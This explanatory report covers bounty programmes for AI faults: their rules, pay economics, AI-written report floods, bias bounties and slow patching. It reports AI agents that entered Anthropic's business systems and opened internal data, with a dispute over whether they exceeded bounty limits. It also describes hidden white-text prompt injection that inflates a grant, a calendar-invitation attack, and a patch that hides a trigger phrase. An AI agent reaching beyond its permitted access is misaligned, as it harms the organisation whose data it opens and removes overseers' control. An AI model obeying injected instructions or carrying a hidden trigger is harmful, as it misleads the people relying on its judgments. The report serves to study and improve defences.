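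Google takes reports of AI abuse through a separate channel, and Microsoft publishes a table of severity ratings for faults in AI systems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) followed companies' AI rules over time and found that Microsoft changed its rules most often, mainly to adjust how it assesses reports and how much it pays for them.

Google's results are the easiest to judge. The company paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023 and let Wang and colleagues study two years of its records. Outsiders know much less about the jailbreak programmes. Anthropic's participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. If few jailbreaks become public in a year, outsiders can't tell whether the defences worked or the company is still dealing with many successful attacks.

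### Which faults fall outside the rules

Piao and colleagues collected the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 had no channel for reporting faults and that only 48 mentioned AI faults in their policies.

Companies readily accept faults that resemble ordinary security failures. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it, and ten of 14 accepted prompt injection. But only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted hallucinations. Ten accepted harmful or insecure output, and 12 excluded it.

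Eight companies excluded AI faults because they saw no demonstrable impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Others said they couldn't reproduce such faults reliably or couldn't fix them. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and because preventing all of them may be impossible.

That makes sense for a chatbot, where the person who tricks the model also reads the answer, but it doesn't work for a grant fund, where one applicant tricks the model and the other 199 lose money. One company in the study came closer to what a fund would need by accepting faults only when the model's output changes a victim's account or data.

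Under typical rules, the white text in application 17 would probably count as prompt injection. A $12,000 grant that should have been $4,000 would not qualify, because the model did what it normally does and nobody can demonstrate a breach. Bounties therefore offer little help with errors of judgment, which are also the hardest for a jury to settle. Piao and colleagues found a similar gap. Most public incidents involved unsafe content, while companies and academics concentrated on technical attacks.

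Companies that accept reports of AI faults usually pay at least as much for them as for other faults. Of 33 programmes with public prices for AI faults, 20 used the same scale as for other faults, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a report from the first half of 2023, predicted that bounties would do less for AI safety than they had done for computer security, because AI faults are harder to fix quickly. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but there is no such line to correct when a model gives dangerous advice. Retraining the model to refuse one wording of a request may still leave it answering many other wordings.

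The best evidence at the time was OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, though some gave further examples of known problems. The researcher blamed the contest's design and suggested asking each entrant for a set of examples pointing to one underlying weakness. Such reports would be more useful, since a single bad answer may be a fluke, but they would take more work to prepare.

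Rethink Priorities also worried that bounties could keep faults hidden from the public. Some people would look for faults in a model and publish them without a bounty, but a company could pay them on condition that they keep quiet. Rethink Priorities preferred a programme in which an independent organisation or a government defines the dangerous behaviour, pays up to $1 million for a demonstration, and publishes every submission that is safe to publish. The model's developer would then not decide which behaviours are covered or which submissions qualify. Such a programme would need separate funding, and the report put the cost of a well-resourced trial at up to $500,000.

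### What higher pay buys

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010. The increase applied mostly to "Tier 0" faults, which affect services with global impact, and rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Their data covered nearly 1,000 faults from 487 researchers. Their comparison group was two other Google programmes that hadn't changed their posted rewards.

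They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of reported faults divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the pay doubles the number of reported faults.

| Type of fault | Faults per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, 48.3 | $1,507, $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
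| High or critical severity | 9.9, 15.3 | $2,292, $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.5, 4.7 | $5,064, $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

From the first row, Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 and it received 13 more faults a month, so each additional fault cost about $11,500. That would be a poor deal for typical faults, but many of the extra ones weren't typical, since the elasticity for Tier 0 faults was 7.24.

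This figure is imprecise, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The study's percentages imply about six Tier 0 faults in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. A tenfold rise in the monthly rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but a few more or fewer faults would change the elasticity a lot.

Wang and colleagues are cautious about the cause. They found a sudden jump in Tier 0 faults in July 2024, but couldn't distinguish the change in the total from chance. The total didn't rise when they excluded faults in Google's cloud products, which got a separate, well-publicised programme that October. The average payment is also hard to interpret because it depends on which faults people report. In the two comparison programmes, it rose 76 per cent although the posted rewards didn't change.

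The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and most of those who found the valuable faults hadn't come from other Google programmes. Established researchers also found more Tier 0 faults than before, while the share of faults in the middling Tier 2 fell by half. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant. Some people come across a fault while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the trouble of writing it up. Others look for faults for a living and go where the pay is best, so higher rewards matter mainly to them.

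An earlier study by Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng (2021) found that the supply of reports responded only weakly to price, and concluded that researchers were motivated mainly by things other than money. Its evidence, summarised in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), came from more than 3,800 monthly records of programmes on HackerOne. Google's overall elasticity of 0.21 fits this weak response to price quite well. The two studies differ mostly because Google's records made it possible to separate the rare, valuable faults from the rest.

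This suggests that a grant fund should pay a lot for faults that could drain the pool and little for minor ones. But Google's data end in December 2024, before AI tools for finding faults became popular. With a team of AI agents, a researcher can respond to a higher reward much faster than someone working alone, and so can someone who only wants to produce plausible reports.

### The flood of AI-written reports

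The bounty platform Bugcrowd reported that the number of reports in its queue had risen by 334 per cent in three weeks. In January 2026 the makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports.

Submitting bad reports can be profitable even when almost all of them are rejected. Suppose an AI tool produces a plausible report for 50 cents, and one in 1,000 earns $1,000. Sending 1,000 reports costs $500 and brings in $1,000. If an engineer on $80 an hour needs 15 minutes to reject each of the others, the company spends almost $20,000 on rejecting reports to find one fault worth $1,000.

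Oyama and colleagues list the measures that platforms and companies have taken in response:

- Cantina, a platform for blockchain software, takes a deposit with each report. It keeps the deposits on spam and returns those on honest mistakes.
- Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment.
- Code4rena sets each person's limit according to their record of valid reports.
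- GitHub has required a working demonstration of every fault since May 2026.
- Bugcrowd permanently bans people who send large numbers of careless reports.
- The Node.js project blocks newcomers with no track record on HackerOne from reporting at all.

Anthropic accepts reports written with AI, but the researcher has to check them and supply a working demonstration. It may close the rest as "Not Applicable".

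These measures affect honest experts very differently. In the example above, a deposit of just over 50 cents would make the 1,000 reports unprofitable. An expert who is right four times in five would forfeit about 10 cents per report on average, even if deposits were kept for honest mistakes. Preparing a working demonstration can take the same expert days. Blocking newcomers doesn't affect established experts, but it shuts out productive newcomers like those Google's higher rewards attracted. Small deposits therefore look like the better first step, although some researchers lack the bank accounts or cards to pay them.

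Lowering the reward is another way to discourage junk reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, acknowledged months before closing its bounty that a smaller reward would also put off some highly skilled researchers.

### When barriers cost more than they save

Oyama and colleagues use a mathematical model to study when such barriers help the company. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe faults. The company pays a bounty if a researcher wins and suffers a loss if an attacker does. Researchers keep joining until another researcher's expected profit would be no greater than the cost of taking part, which includes deposits, paperwork and the time needed to prove a fault. Attackers never use the platform, so its rules put no burden on them.

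The company's cost is

C = K(aL + wp) + βE

where K is the chance that a severe fault remains when the company releases the software, a and w are the expected numbers of wins by attackers and researchers for each such fault, L is the loss from an attack and p is the bounty. E is the researchers' total search effort, and β is the cost of reading the reports that each unit of effort generates.

In the base case there are ten attackers, L is 30 and p is 20.46. A new rule raises the cost of taking part by about 36 per cent, from 0.1285 to 0.1750, and the number of expert researchers falls from 25.81 to 8.79. Each remaining expert searches harder because they have fewer rivals, but the experts' total effort still falls from about 9.25 to 3.68.

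| Reading cost per unit of effort (β) | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.80 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

When reading is free, the rule leaves the company 1.18 worse off because attackers win more often. The rule also gives the company 5.57 fewer units of effort to process, so the company gains overall when β, the cost of processing each unit, exceeds 1.18/5.57, or about 0.211. Oyama and colleagues changed the assumptions in 13 ways and found a positive threshold every time, but it varied widely. It was 0.118 when an attack cost the company 10 and 0.849 when an attack cost 100. For companies with the most to lose from an attack, the rule is therefore worthwhile only if reading is very expensive.

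These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. A company that keeps adjusting the bounty gains nothing from barriers in the base case, because it can pay less if it wants fewer reports. At a β of 0.20, its best response to the new rule is to raise the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. Even then, it keeps only 42 per cent of its experts.

The platform may not notice that the company is becoming less safe, because the average participant appears more successful. Each remaining expert's chance of being first to find a given fault rises from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

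A company can use its own records to check roughly whether the barriers helped. They certainly did if the company saved more on reading reports and paying bounties than the number of severe reports it lost multiplied by the cost of an attack. Suppose a rule saves $30,000 and the company receives two fewer valid reports of severe faults. If an attack would cost $10,000, the company loses at most $20,000, so the rule was worth it. If an attack would cost $100,000, the possible loss is $200,000, and the company can't tell whether the rule was worth it, because attackers may not have found the two unreported faults.

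The model leaves out the junk reports that the barriers are meant to stop. A rule that deterred 1,000 spammers and no experts would have no benefit in the model, so the model probably makes barriers look worse than they are. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same faults. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND in which the overlap was below 1 per cent after 90 days and about 40 per cent after 14 years. Where the overlap is small, losing researchers does less to help attackers.

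For these reasons, the 0.211 figure isn't a guide for any real company. The argument about whom the barriers burden is more useful. A cheating applicant will never pay the grant fund's deposit or fill in its forms, so every barrier burdens the people trying to catch that applicant. A filter that removes junk reports without deterring experts would be better than any of these barriers, if it rarely rejects genuine reports.

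### How hunters inflate their claims

The simplest way to abuse a bounty program is to report the same fault several times. If one mistake affects ten pages of a website, a researcher could send ten reports and ask for $1,000 each. Anthropic pays one bounty for all faults that share an underlying cause. It also asks for one fault per report, except when a researcher has to combine several to show the harm they can do.

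Two people can also report the same fault, by chance or by agreement. Anthropic pays only for the first report it can fully reproduce, so an accomplice's copy earns nothing. But this rule creates a race like the one among challengers. An honest researcher may spend a week on a fault and lose the bounty to someone who reported it an hour earlier, which becomes more likely as more people take part. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of a bounty platform during the COVID-19 pandemic, when an influx of researchers produced a disproportionate number of duplicates and lowered the expected reward for valid work.

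Hunters also have a reason to call a minor fault critical when the top reward is many times the bottom one and reviewers merely correct inflated ratings. Google's deductions for poor reports and limited attacks help discourage this, since an inflated claim may lead reviewers to look more closely at its weak points. A working demonstration helps more, because it shows what the fault can do.

The most serious abuse is creating a fault in order to report it. An employee could leave a weakness in the company's software, tell a friend where it is and split the bounty. As with bets, larger rewards make this more tempting. Anthropic excludes compromises involving an insider, but it can apply that rule only if it discovers the connection. Companies keep records of who changed which piece of code, so an employee whose work keeps producing bounties for the same outsider would attract attention. An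 open grant fund has less protection because it knows little about its submitters.

### How owners can avoid paying

Once a company has read a report, it has what it needs to fix the fault. It can then call the report a duplicate, lower its severity rating or rule it out of scope, and the hunter has no jury to appeal to. Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a fault exists.

Payment depends heavily on how Anthropic classifies a report. A report can earn $100 if it leads Anthropic only to add a warning to its documentation, or if an outside supplier fixes the fault after Anthropic contacts it. Anthropic has also told hunters that it is already working on a general fix for faults that bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool. It still welcomes reports of these faults but will probably close as duplicates those that the fix will cover. Each rule has good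 reasons behind it, and a company shouldn't pay twice for something it already knows. But researchers can't see Anthropic's list of planned fixes, so they have to trust Anthropic about what is on it.

OpenAI's two bounty teams can pass reports between the safety and security programmes, according to SecurityWeek. This saves researchers from guessing the right category, but it also lets OpenAI choose which price list applies.

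An honest reviewer can also reject a valid report. The security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and reviewers closed the reports as "informative", a label that carries no payment. The reviewers required proof that someone could exploit the keys, a rule aimed at spammers, but GitGuardian would have had to break the law by carrying out an actual attack to get it.

Unfair rejections eventually harm the company too. Suppose a professional expects a search to take $8,000 worth of time and have a one-in-four chance of earning a $35,000 bounty. The expected reward is $8,750, so the search is worthwhile. If the company wrongly rejects one valid report in ten, the expected reward falls to $7,875 and the professional no longer has a financial reason to search. A company that runs a bounty for years therefore has some reason to be fair, but that reason is weaker if hunters can't compare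 their experiences. The secrecy rules in the jailbreak programmes make such comparisons difficult.

A company could make its decisions easier to check without giving up control. When it received a report, it could publish a dated, tamper-proof fingerprint of the text. If it later rejected another report as a duplicate, it could show the submitter the earlier one, and the fingerprint would prove that the company hadn't written it afterwards. An outside reviewer could also hear appeals over bounties above a certain sum. That would turn part of the bounty into a paid challenge, and the company would similarly need to discourage hopeless appeals.

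### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 a dispute began over whether a group of bounty hunters had followed the rules. Cathedral, a security company founded a few months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

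Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Anthropic (2026) had closed its unpaid reporting channel in May and moved all reports into the paid bounty, so the bounty's limits on opening and keeping data applied.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems. It said the agents never reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage, adds that the agents reached some business contacts and basic account records. Anthropic's spokesperson said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

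Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security, not fully following the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, as good security practice requires. It presented the result as a warning to American companies that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

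Both companies had something to gain from their version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, and a famous break-in is good advertising. If Anthropic treated the faults as ones for outside suppliers to fix, its rules would have set the bounty at $100, too little to have been much of a motive for Cathedral. Anthropic had an interest in making the intrusion look small.

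The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although many companies struggle with this. His opinion supports the value of the finding but doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules.

That depends partly on what "minimum" means. To prove that an intruder could read internal messages, a researcher may have to open one. Opening 50 would be harder to justify, unless they came from different systems and each showed a separate fault. Anthropic tells researchers to avoid using a fault beyond what is "minimally required" to prove it, but doesn't give a number. Its rules also let Anthropic decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise not to sue depends on that decision. An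 independent reviewer with the logs from both companies could establish what the agents opened and what Cathedral disclosed, but the bounty rules don't provide for one.

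## From a found fault to a corrected system

A company that pays a bounty has usually confirmed a fault, but fixing it can take months. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for security faults. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count that, as of 22 May, it had reported 1,596 faults to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97. Paying more for discovery wouldn't have helped with the other 1,499, because they had already been found.

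### What each scheme corrects

Suppose white text has inflated three applications' grants, and a checker spots only the text in application 17.

| Scheme | What changes | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | The price and grant for application 17, at once | The other two grants and the model |
| Challenge decided by a jury | The grant for application 17, after the verdict | The other two grants and the model |
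| Slashing | The submitter loses money | All three grants, unless another rule corrects them |
| Re-weighting the models | The misled model has less influence on every grant | The fault in that model, and any fault the models share |
| Bounty report | Nothing until the owner acts | Everything until then |

Only re-weighting affects the two applications that nobody noticed. If the misled model adds $8,000 to its figure for each of them, and the fund cuts the model's weight from 0.5 to 0.2, the extra money in each grant falls from $4,000 to $1,600. But the fund also loses much of what the model did well on the other 197 applications.

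Slashing gives the submitter a reason to repair the model before the next round, but no information about how to do so. A submitter who can't work it out may leave.

### Paying for the repair along with the fault

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a scheme that pays only for faults that come with a tested repair. The scheme was designed for models that work badly for some groups of people, but a group can be any set of cases that a rule can pick out.

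Suppose the grant fund has a model that predicts whether a jury would fund an application, and its predictions are wrong 25 per cent of the time. The fund has thousands of past applications with jury verdicts. It publishes some for finders to study and holds back the rest for testing.

A finder notices that the model does badly on applications translated from other languages, and submits two programs. The first, g, picks out the applications in this group. The second, h, is a model that does better on them. The fund then takes these steps:

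1. It runs both programs on the held-out applications. It measures μ, the group's share of all applications, and Δ, the current model's error on the group minus h's error.
2. It accepts the submission if μΔ is at least a set minimum, ε.
3. It patches the model with a new rule. If g picks out an application, the fund uses h's answer, and otherwise it uses the old model's.
4. It rechecks every group that it repaired earlier. If an earlier version of the model did better on one of them by enough to pass the same test, it adds a rule that sends that group back to that version. It repeats this until no group needs it.
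5. It pays the finder in proportion to μΔ.

If the group makes up 10 per cent of applications and its error falls from 30 to 18 per cent, μΔ is 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.18) = 0.012. The model's total error falls by 1.2 percentage points, from 25 to 23.8 per cent. At $1,000 a point, the finder earns $1,200.

If every patch must lower total error by at least 1 percentage point, there can be at most 100 patches, because error can't exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero. This fund's model starts at 25 per cent error, so the fund can accept at most 25 patches and pay at most $25,000. This limit prevents anyone from earning unlimited money by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same thing. However, whoever built the starting model could deliberately leave it wrong on an easy group and have a friend sell the patch.

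The fourth step matters because groups overlap. Suppose a later patch helps first-time applicants as a whole but raises the error on translated applications from 18 to 32 per cent. Sending translated applications back to the earlier version lowers total error by another 1.4 points, so the fund adds that rule. The rule might undo part of the patch for first-time applicants, so the fund checks again. The process must end because each extra rule has to lower total error by at least the minimum and counts towards the same limit.

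The algorithm guarantees only that a repaired group's error stays within ε/μ of the best level it has reached. With a 1-point minimum and a group that makes up 10 per cent of cases, that margin is 10 points, so the error on translated applications could climb from 18 to almost 28 per cent without triggering a repair. A group that makes up less than 1 per cent of cases can't qualify for a patch, even if h corrects every mistake. Twitter's 2021 contest for finding bias in its image-cropping tool had a similar weakness. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reports critics' complaints that the contest's scoring favoured faults affecting many people and so discouraged searches for harm to small minorities.

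### Why one bad answer isn't enough

A finder can't earn a bias bounty by submitting application 17 alone. A model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time makes 2,500 mistakes on 10,000 applications, and anyone with the verdicts could list them and ask for payment. The list wouldn't show whether the mistakes had a common cause, or whether fixing them would help with the next 10,000. The fund can run g on applications the finder has never seen, which makes it much harder to pass off a few hand-picked mistakes as a pattern.

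The finder has to supply h because some groups are hard for every model. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of blurry photographs, where a model may well make more mistakes but nobody can do better with the same pictures. This requirement excludes people who can recognise a fault but can't train a model. The designers suggest a tool that would build g from a finder's examples and then try to train h automatically.

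Like a prediction market, the scheme rewards people for matching the jury's biases. It can't correct errors on people who are missing from the data, or errors caused by missing information. But if a group's error stays high after many people have tried to lower it, the fund has a good idea of where to collect better data.

Because the test measures averages, a dishonest finder could submit an h that improves the answers on translated applications but awards a huge grant to any project with a certain phrase in its description. The patch will pass unless that phrase appears in the held-out applications. The fund would need to inspect h as well as test it, which is difficult if h is a large model.

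### Two classroom trials

The main trials of this algorithm took place in university courses in 2022 and 2023, before today's AI agents existed, and the students weren't competing for money. In the first, 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania patched models that made predictions from US census data. Teams that combined their own analysis with automatic searches did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

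One of the most successful teams made 15 patches and cut its model's error from 27.96 to 16.68 per cent. The first two patches, one for men and one for women, replaced the whole starting model and cut the error to 16.98 per cent. The other 13, for groups such as estate agents and accountants, cut it by only another 0.30 points in total. If the algorithm had required each patch to cut the error by at least 1 point, it would have accepted only the first two.

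*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial in which 139 students worked on one shared model that predicted people's incomes. Their 45 teams made 6,914 submissions, and 20 patches to the shared model passed. Each team also built its own model, and the shared model narrowly beat the best of these, with an error score of 17,010 against 17,012. The shared model had started out fairly accurate, so there was little to correct.

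Human judgment still helped in choosing groups. When patches to the teams' own models are counted, groups that students chose by hand passed 26 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for groups that algorithms chose. One team automated its search and made 3,137 submissions, which blocked the queue for everyone else. Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend a daily limit on submissions.

A limit would also protect the test data. Repeated attempts leak the hidden answers, as they do on contest leaderboards, so some patches will eventually pass by luck. In the first trial, students saw their error on the held-out data after every attempt, so some of the smallest improvements may not be real. The successful team's last patch covered only 0.09 per cent of the records.

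The 2022 algorithm reduces this leak by revealing only whether a submission passed. To be confident that accepted patches work on new cases, the number of held-out cases must be at least

n = 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where U is the number of submissions and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 submissions, a 5 per cent chance of failure and ε at 1 point, n is about 690 million. A million submissions would raise it only to about 1.1 billion, so the scheme copes well with crowds, but detecting small improvements takes an enormous amount of data. Even with that much data, the formula guarantees only half a point of real improvement per patch, which doubles the maximum number of patches.

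This is a worst-case guarantee, and more elaborate methods would cut the requirement about tenfold. The 2023 trial managed with roughly 73,000 held-out records. When its organisers replayed the submissions, a lower minimum made the model overfit and a higher one made it perform worse. A fund with jury verdicts on a few hundred projects could safely accept only very large improvements.

### Faults without a clean patch

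A bias-bounty patch changes the old model's answers only for the chosen group. Retraining a large language model also affects its answers to other questions, because it uses the same parameters for every question. If the fund trains its model to ignore hidden instructions, the model may also start giving lower scores to honest projects that discuss computer security.

The fund can sometimes avoid retraining. Here g could be a program that detects text no human reader would see, and h could be the same model reading a copy with that text removed. This would correct all three inflated grants, but it wouldn't catch an applicant who makes the same request in visible text.

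When retraining is the only way to fix a fault, the fund can keep a set of test cases for every fault it has fixed and run them all on each new version. If an old fault comes back, the fund can send the affected cases to the previous version, provided it can still run that version. A fund that rents a commercial model may lose that option when the company withdraws the old version.

Some repairs cost more than the owner wants to spend. Kucenko and colleagues point out that a report of bias may force a company to start again with new data or retire the model, so companies have a financial reason not to ask for such reports. Their search, which ran to late 2024, found only five bias bounty programmes, all short contests. Twitter was the only company that had tested its own AI tool this way, and it had already partly retired the tool.

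Other faults affect several companies. An attack using a calendar invitation worked on both ChatGPT and Gemini, and fixing one did not fix the other. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a finder has to notify each company separately. The reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and many researchers didn't know which forms existed.

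Longpre and colleagues' reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It turns the answers into a report in a standard format that software can read. The finder can then send the report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and fault databases. Security researchers tried early versions on real faults they had found, and the team changed the form in response. The team hasn't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

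Sending one report to many companies makes a leak more likely. If ten companies receive it and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent. The first company to release a fix may also show attackers how to exploit the other nine. Since each company benefits when a rival pays for the search, all of them may offer too little. A jointly funded bounty would deal with that problem, though the companies would have to agree on who pays when only some of them have the fault.

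### When finding gets cheaper than fixing

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the cost of correcting a software fault into five parts: finding a possible fault, confirming it, working out how much harm it could do, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing that fix. AI has made finding possible faults much cheaper, but reviewing and releasing fixes still depends largely on the few people who know the software well enough to approve a change.

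When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched Mozilla's Firefox browser for security faults, it produced 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them as real. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking the reports cost $255 to $2,545 per real fault, assuming each report took half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. Nobody has published the actual hours. For comparison, they calculate that a separate search with Mythos Preview cost at most about $400 to $800 per reported finding.

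Suppose a team receives 112 reports a month, spends one hour checking each, and spends eight hours fixing each of the 22 real faults. That takes 288 hours, which a team with 300 hours a month can manage. If cheaper searches bring in ten times as many reports of the same quality, the work grows to 2,880 hours a month, and the backlog grows each month by nearly nine months of work. Larger bounties for finding faults would make the backlog longer.

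Some projects can avoid the queue. Mozilla fixed 423 security faults in Firefox in April 2026, and it reported 271 faults found by Mythos Preview for a single version of the browser. It already had systems for testing suspected faults, removing duplicates and taking each fix through to release. Many open-source projects rely instead on volunteers to do this work in their evenings.

Project Glasswing has moved more slowly. Five months after it began, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8 per cent of the findings. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached the software's maintainers, and about 8 per cent of those had led to a confirmed fix. Much of the delay therefore came before any maintainer saw a report. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch faults.

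In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few faults had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Some of the findings may be less serious than the headline total suggests. By VulnCheck's count, the project had withdrawn 245 of them, which is more than had been fixed.

Fixing faults in a hurry can cause new ones. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of publicly disclosed software faults passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the faults that Mythos had found. Rushed patches may have contributed to some of that month's outages at large companies and government agencies. Ordinary software has no equivalent of the bias bounty's fourth step unless somebody writes the tests.

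Pesoli and colleagues propose judging AI fault-finding in open-source software by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. They expect bounty programmes to pay less for bare suspicions and more for reports that include a reliable demonstration, a test and a proposed patch. They also recommend explaining what the patch changes and what it might break, because a maintainer still has to review a stranger's work.

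Jurors are in short supply in the grant fund. Reviewing a hundred AI-written challenges at two hours each would take 200 hours of their time, even if every challenge were sincere. A challenger who groups 20 similar errors and proposes one correction for all of them creates far less work for the jury than one who files 20 separate disputes.

### When it pays to keep a fault secret

Some buyers pay for faults because nobody has fixed them. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2024 price list from Crowdfense, a company that buys ways of breaking into devices, which offered $5 million to $7 million for a reliable, exclusive iPhone attack. Most faults can't be turned into such an attack, but a finder who has one gives up millions of dollars by reporting it instead of selling it, and few bounties could match that amount.

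Speculators can also profit from keeping smaller secrets. The speculator who bet against application 17 could make $156 by correcting its price. If two applications with white text appear in each of the next five rounds, knowing about the weakness is worth up to $1,560. A $1,000 bounty wouldn't be enough to make reporting it worthwhile, because the fund would then repair the model and end the speculator's income. The fund would have to pay more for a report of the general fault than a speculator can earn from individual cases.

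A finder may also wait for a better price. If s is the chance that nobody else reports the fault in the meantime, waiting pays when

s × later reward > reward now

Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest raising rewards as a contest goes on, because improvements get harder to find. But if a patch earns $1,000 today and $1,500 next month, a finder earns more on average by holding it back when the chance of losing it to a rival is less than one in three. A reward that falls over time would encourage early reports, but it would pay least for the faults that take longest to find. AI tools may make waiting riskier if they lead several people to the same fault within weeks.

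Publication deadlines give a system's owner a reason to fix faults promptly. Twitter's bias contest, for example, let entrants publish their findings after a set time without asking permission. But suppose a team that can fix 20 faults a month receives 200 reports with a three-month deadline. It will fix 60, and finders will publish the other 140 before they are fixed. Setting earlier deadlines for the most dangerous faults and later ones for the rest would help.

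Keeping reports private until the deadline also protects users less than it used to. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a fault into a working attack, so projects need to release fixes faster. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures showing that, of 884 faults first known to be exploited in 2025, about 29 per cent were already under attack by the day they were published.

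Staged payment gives the finder a reason to help with the repair. A fund could split a $10,000 bounty into $5,000 when it confirms the fault, $3,000 when a fix passes the finder's test, and $2,000 if other versions of the same attack still fail three months later. The last payment discourages the finder from saving a second version to sell later, as long as the fund doesn't pay a full new bounty for it.

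This arrangement is weak because the finder has to rely on the owner. If owners fixed only 8 per cent of the faults reported to them, the $5,000 that depends on a repair would be worth at most $400 to a finder deciding whether to start work. The owner would also save money by doing nothing. The fund should therefore set a date on which the second payment falls due, whether or not the owner has fixed the fault.
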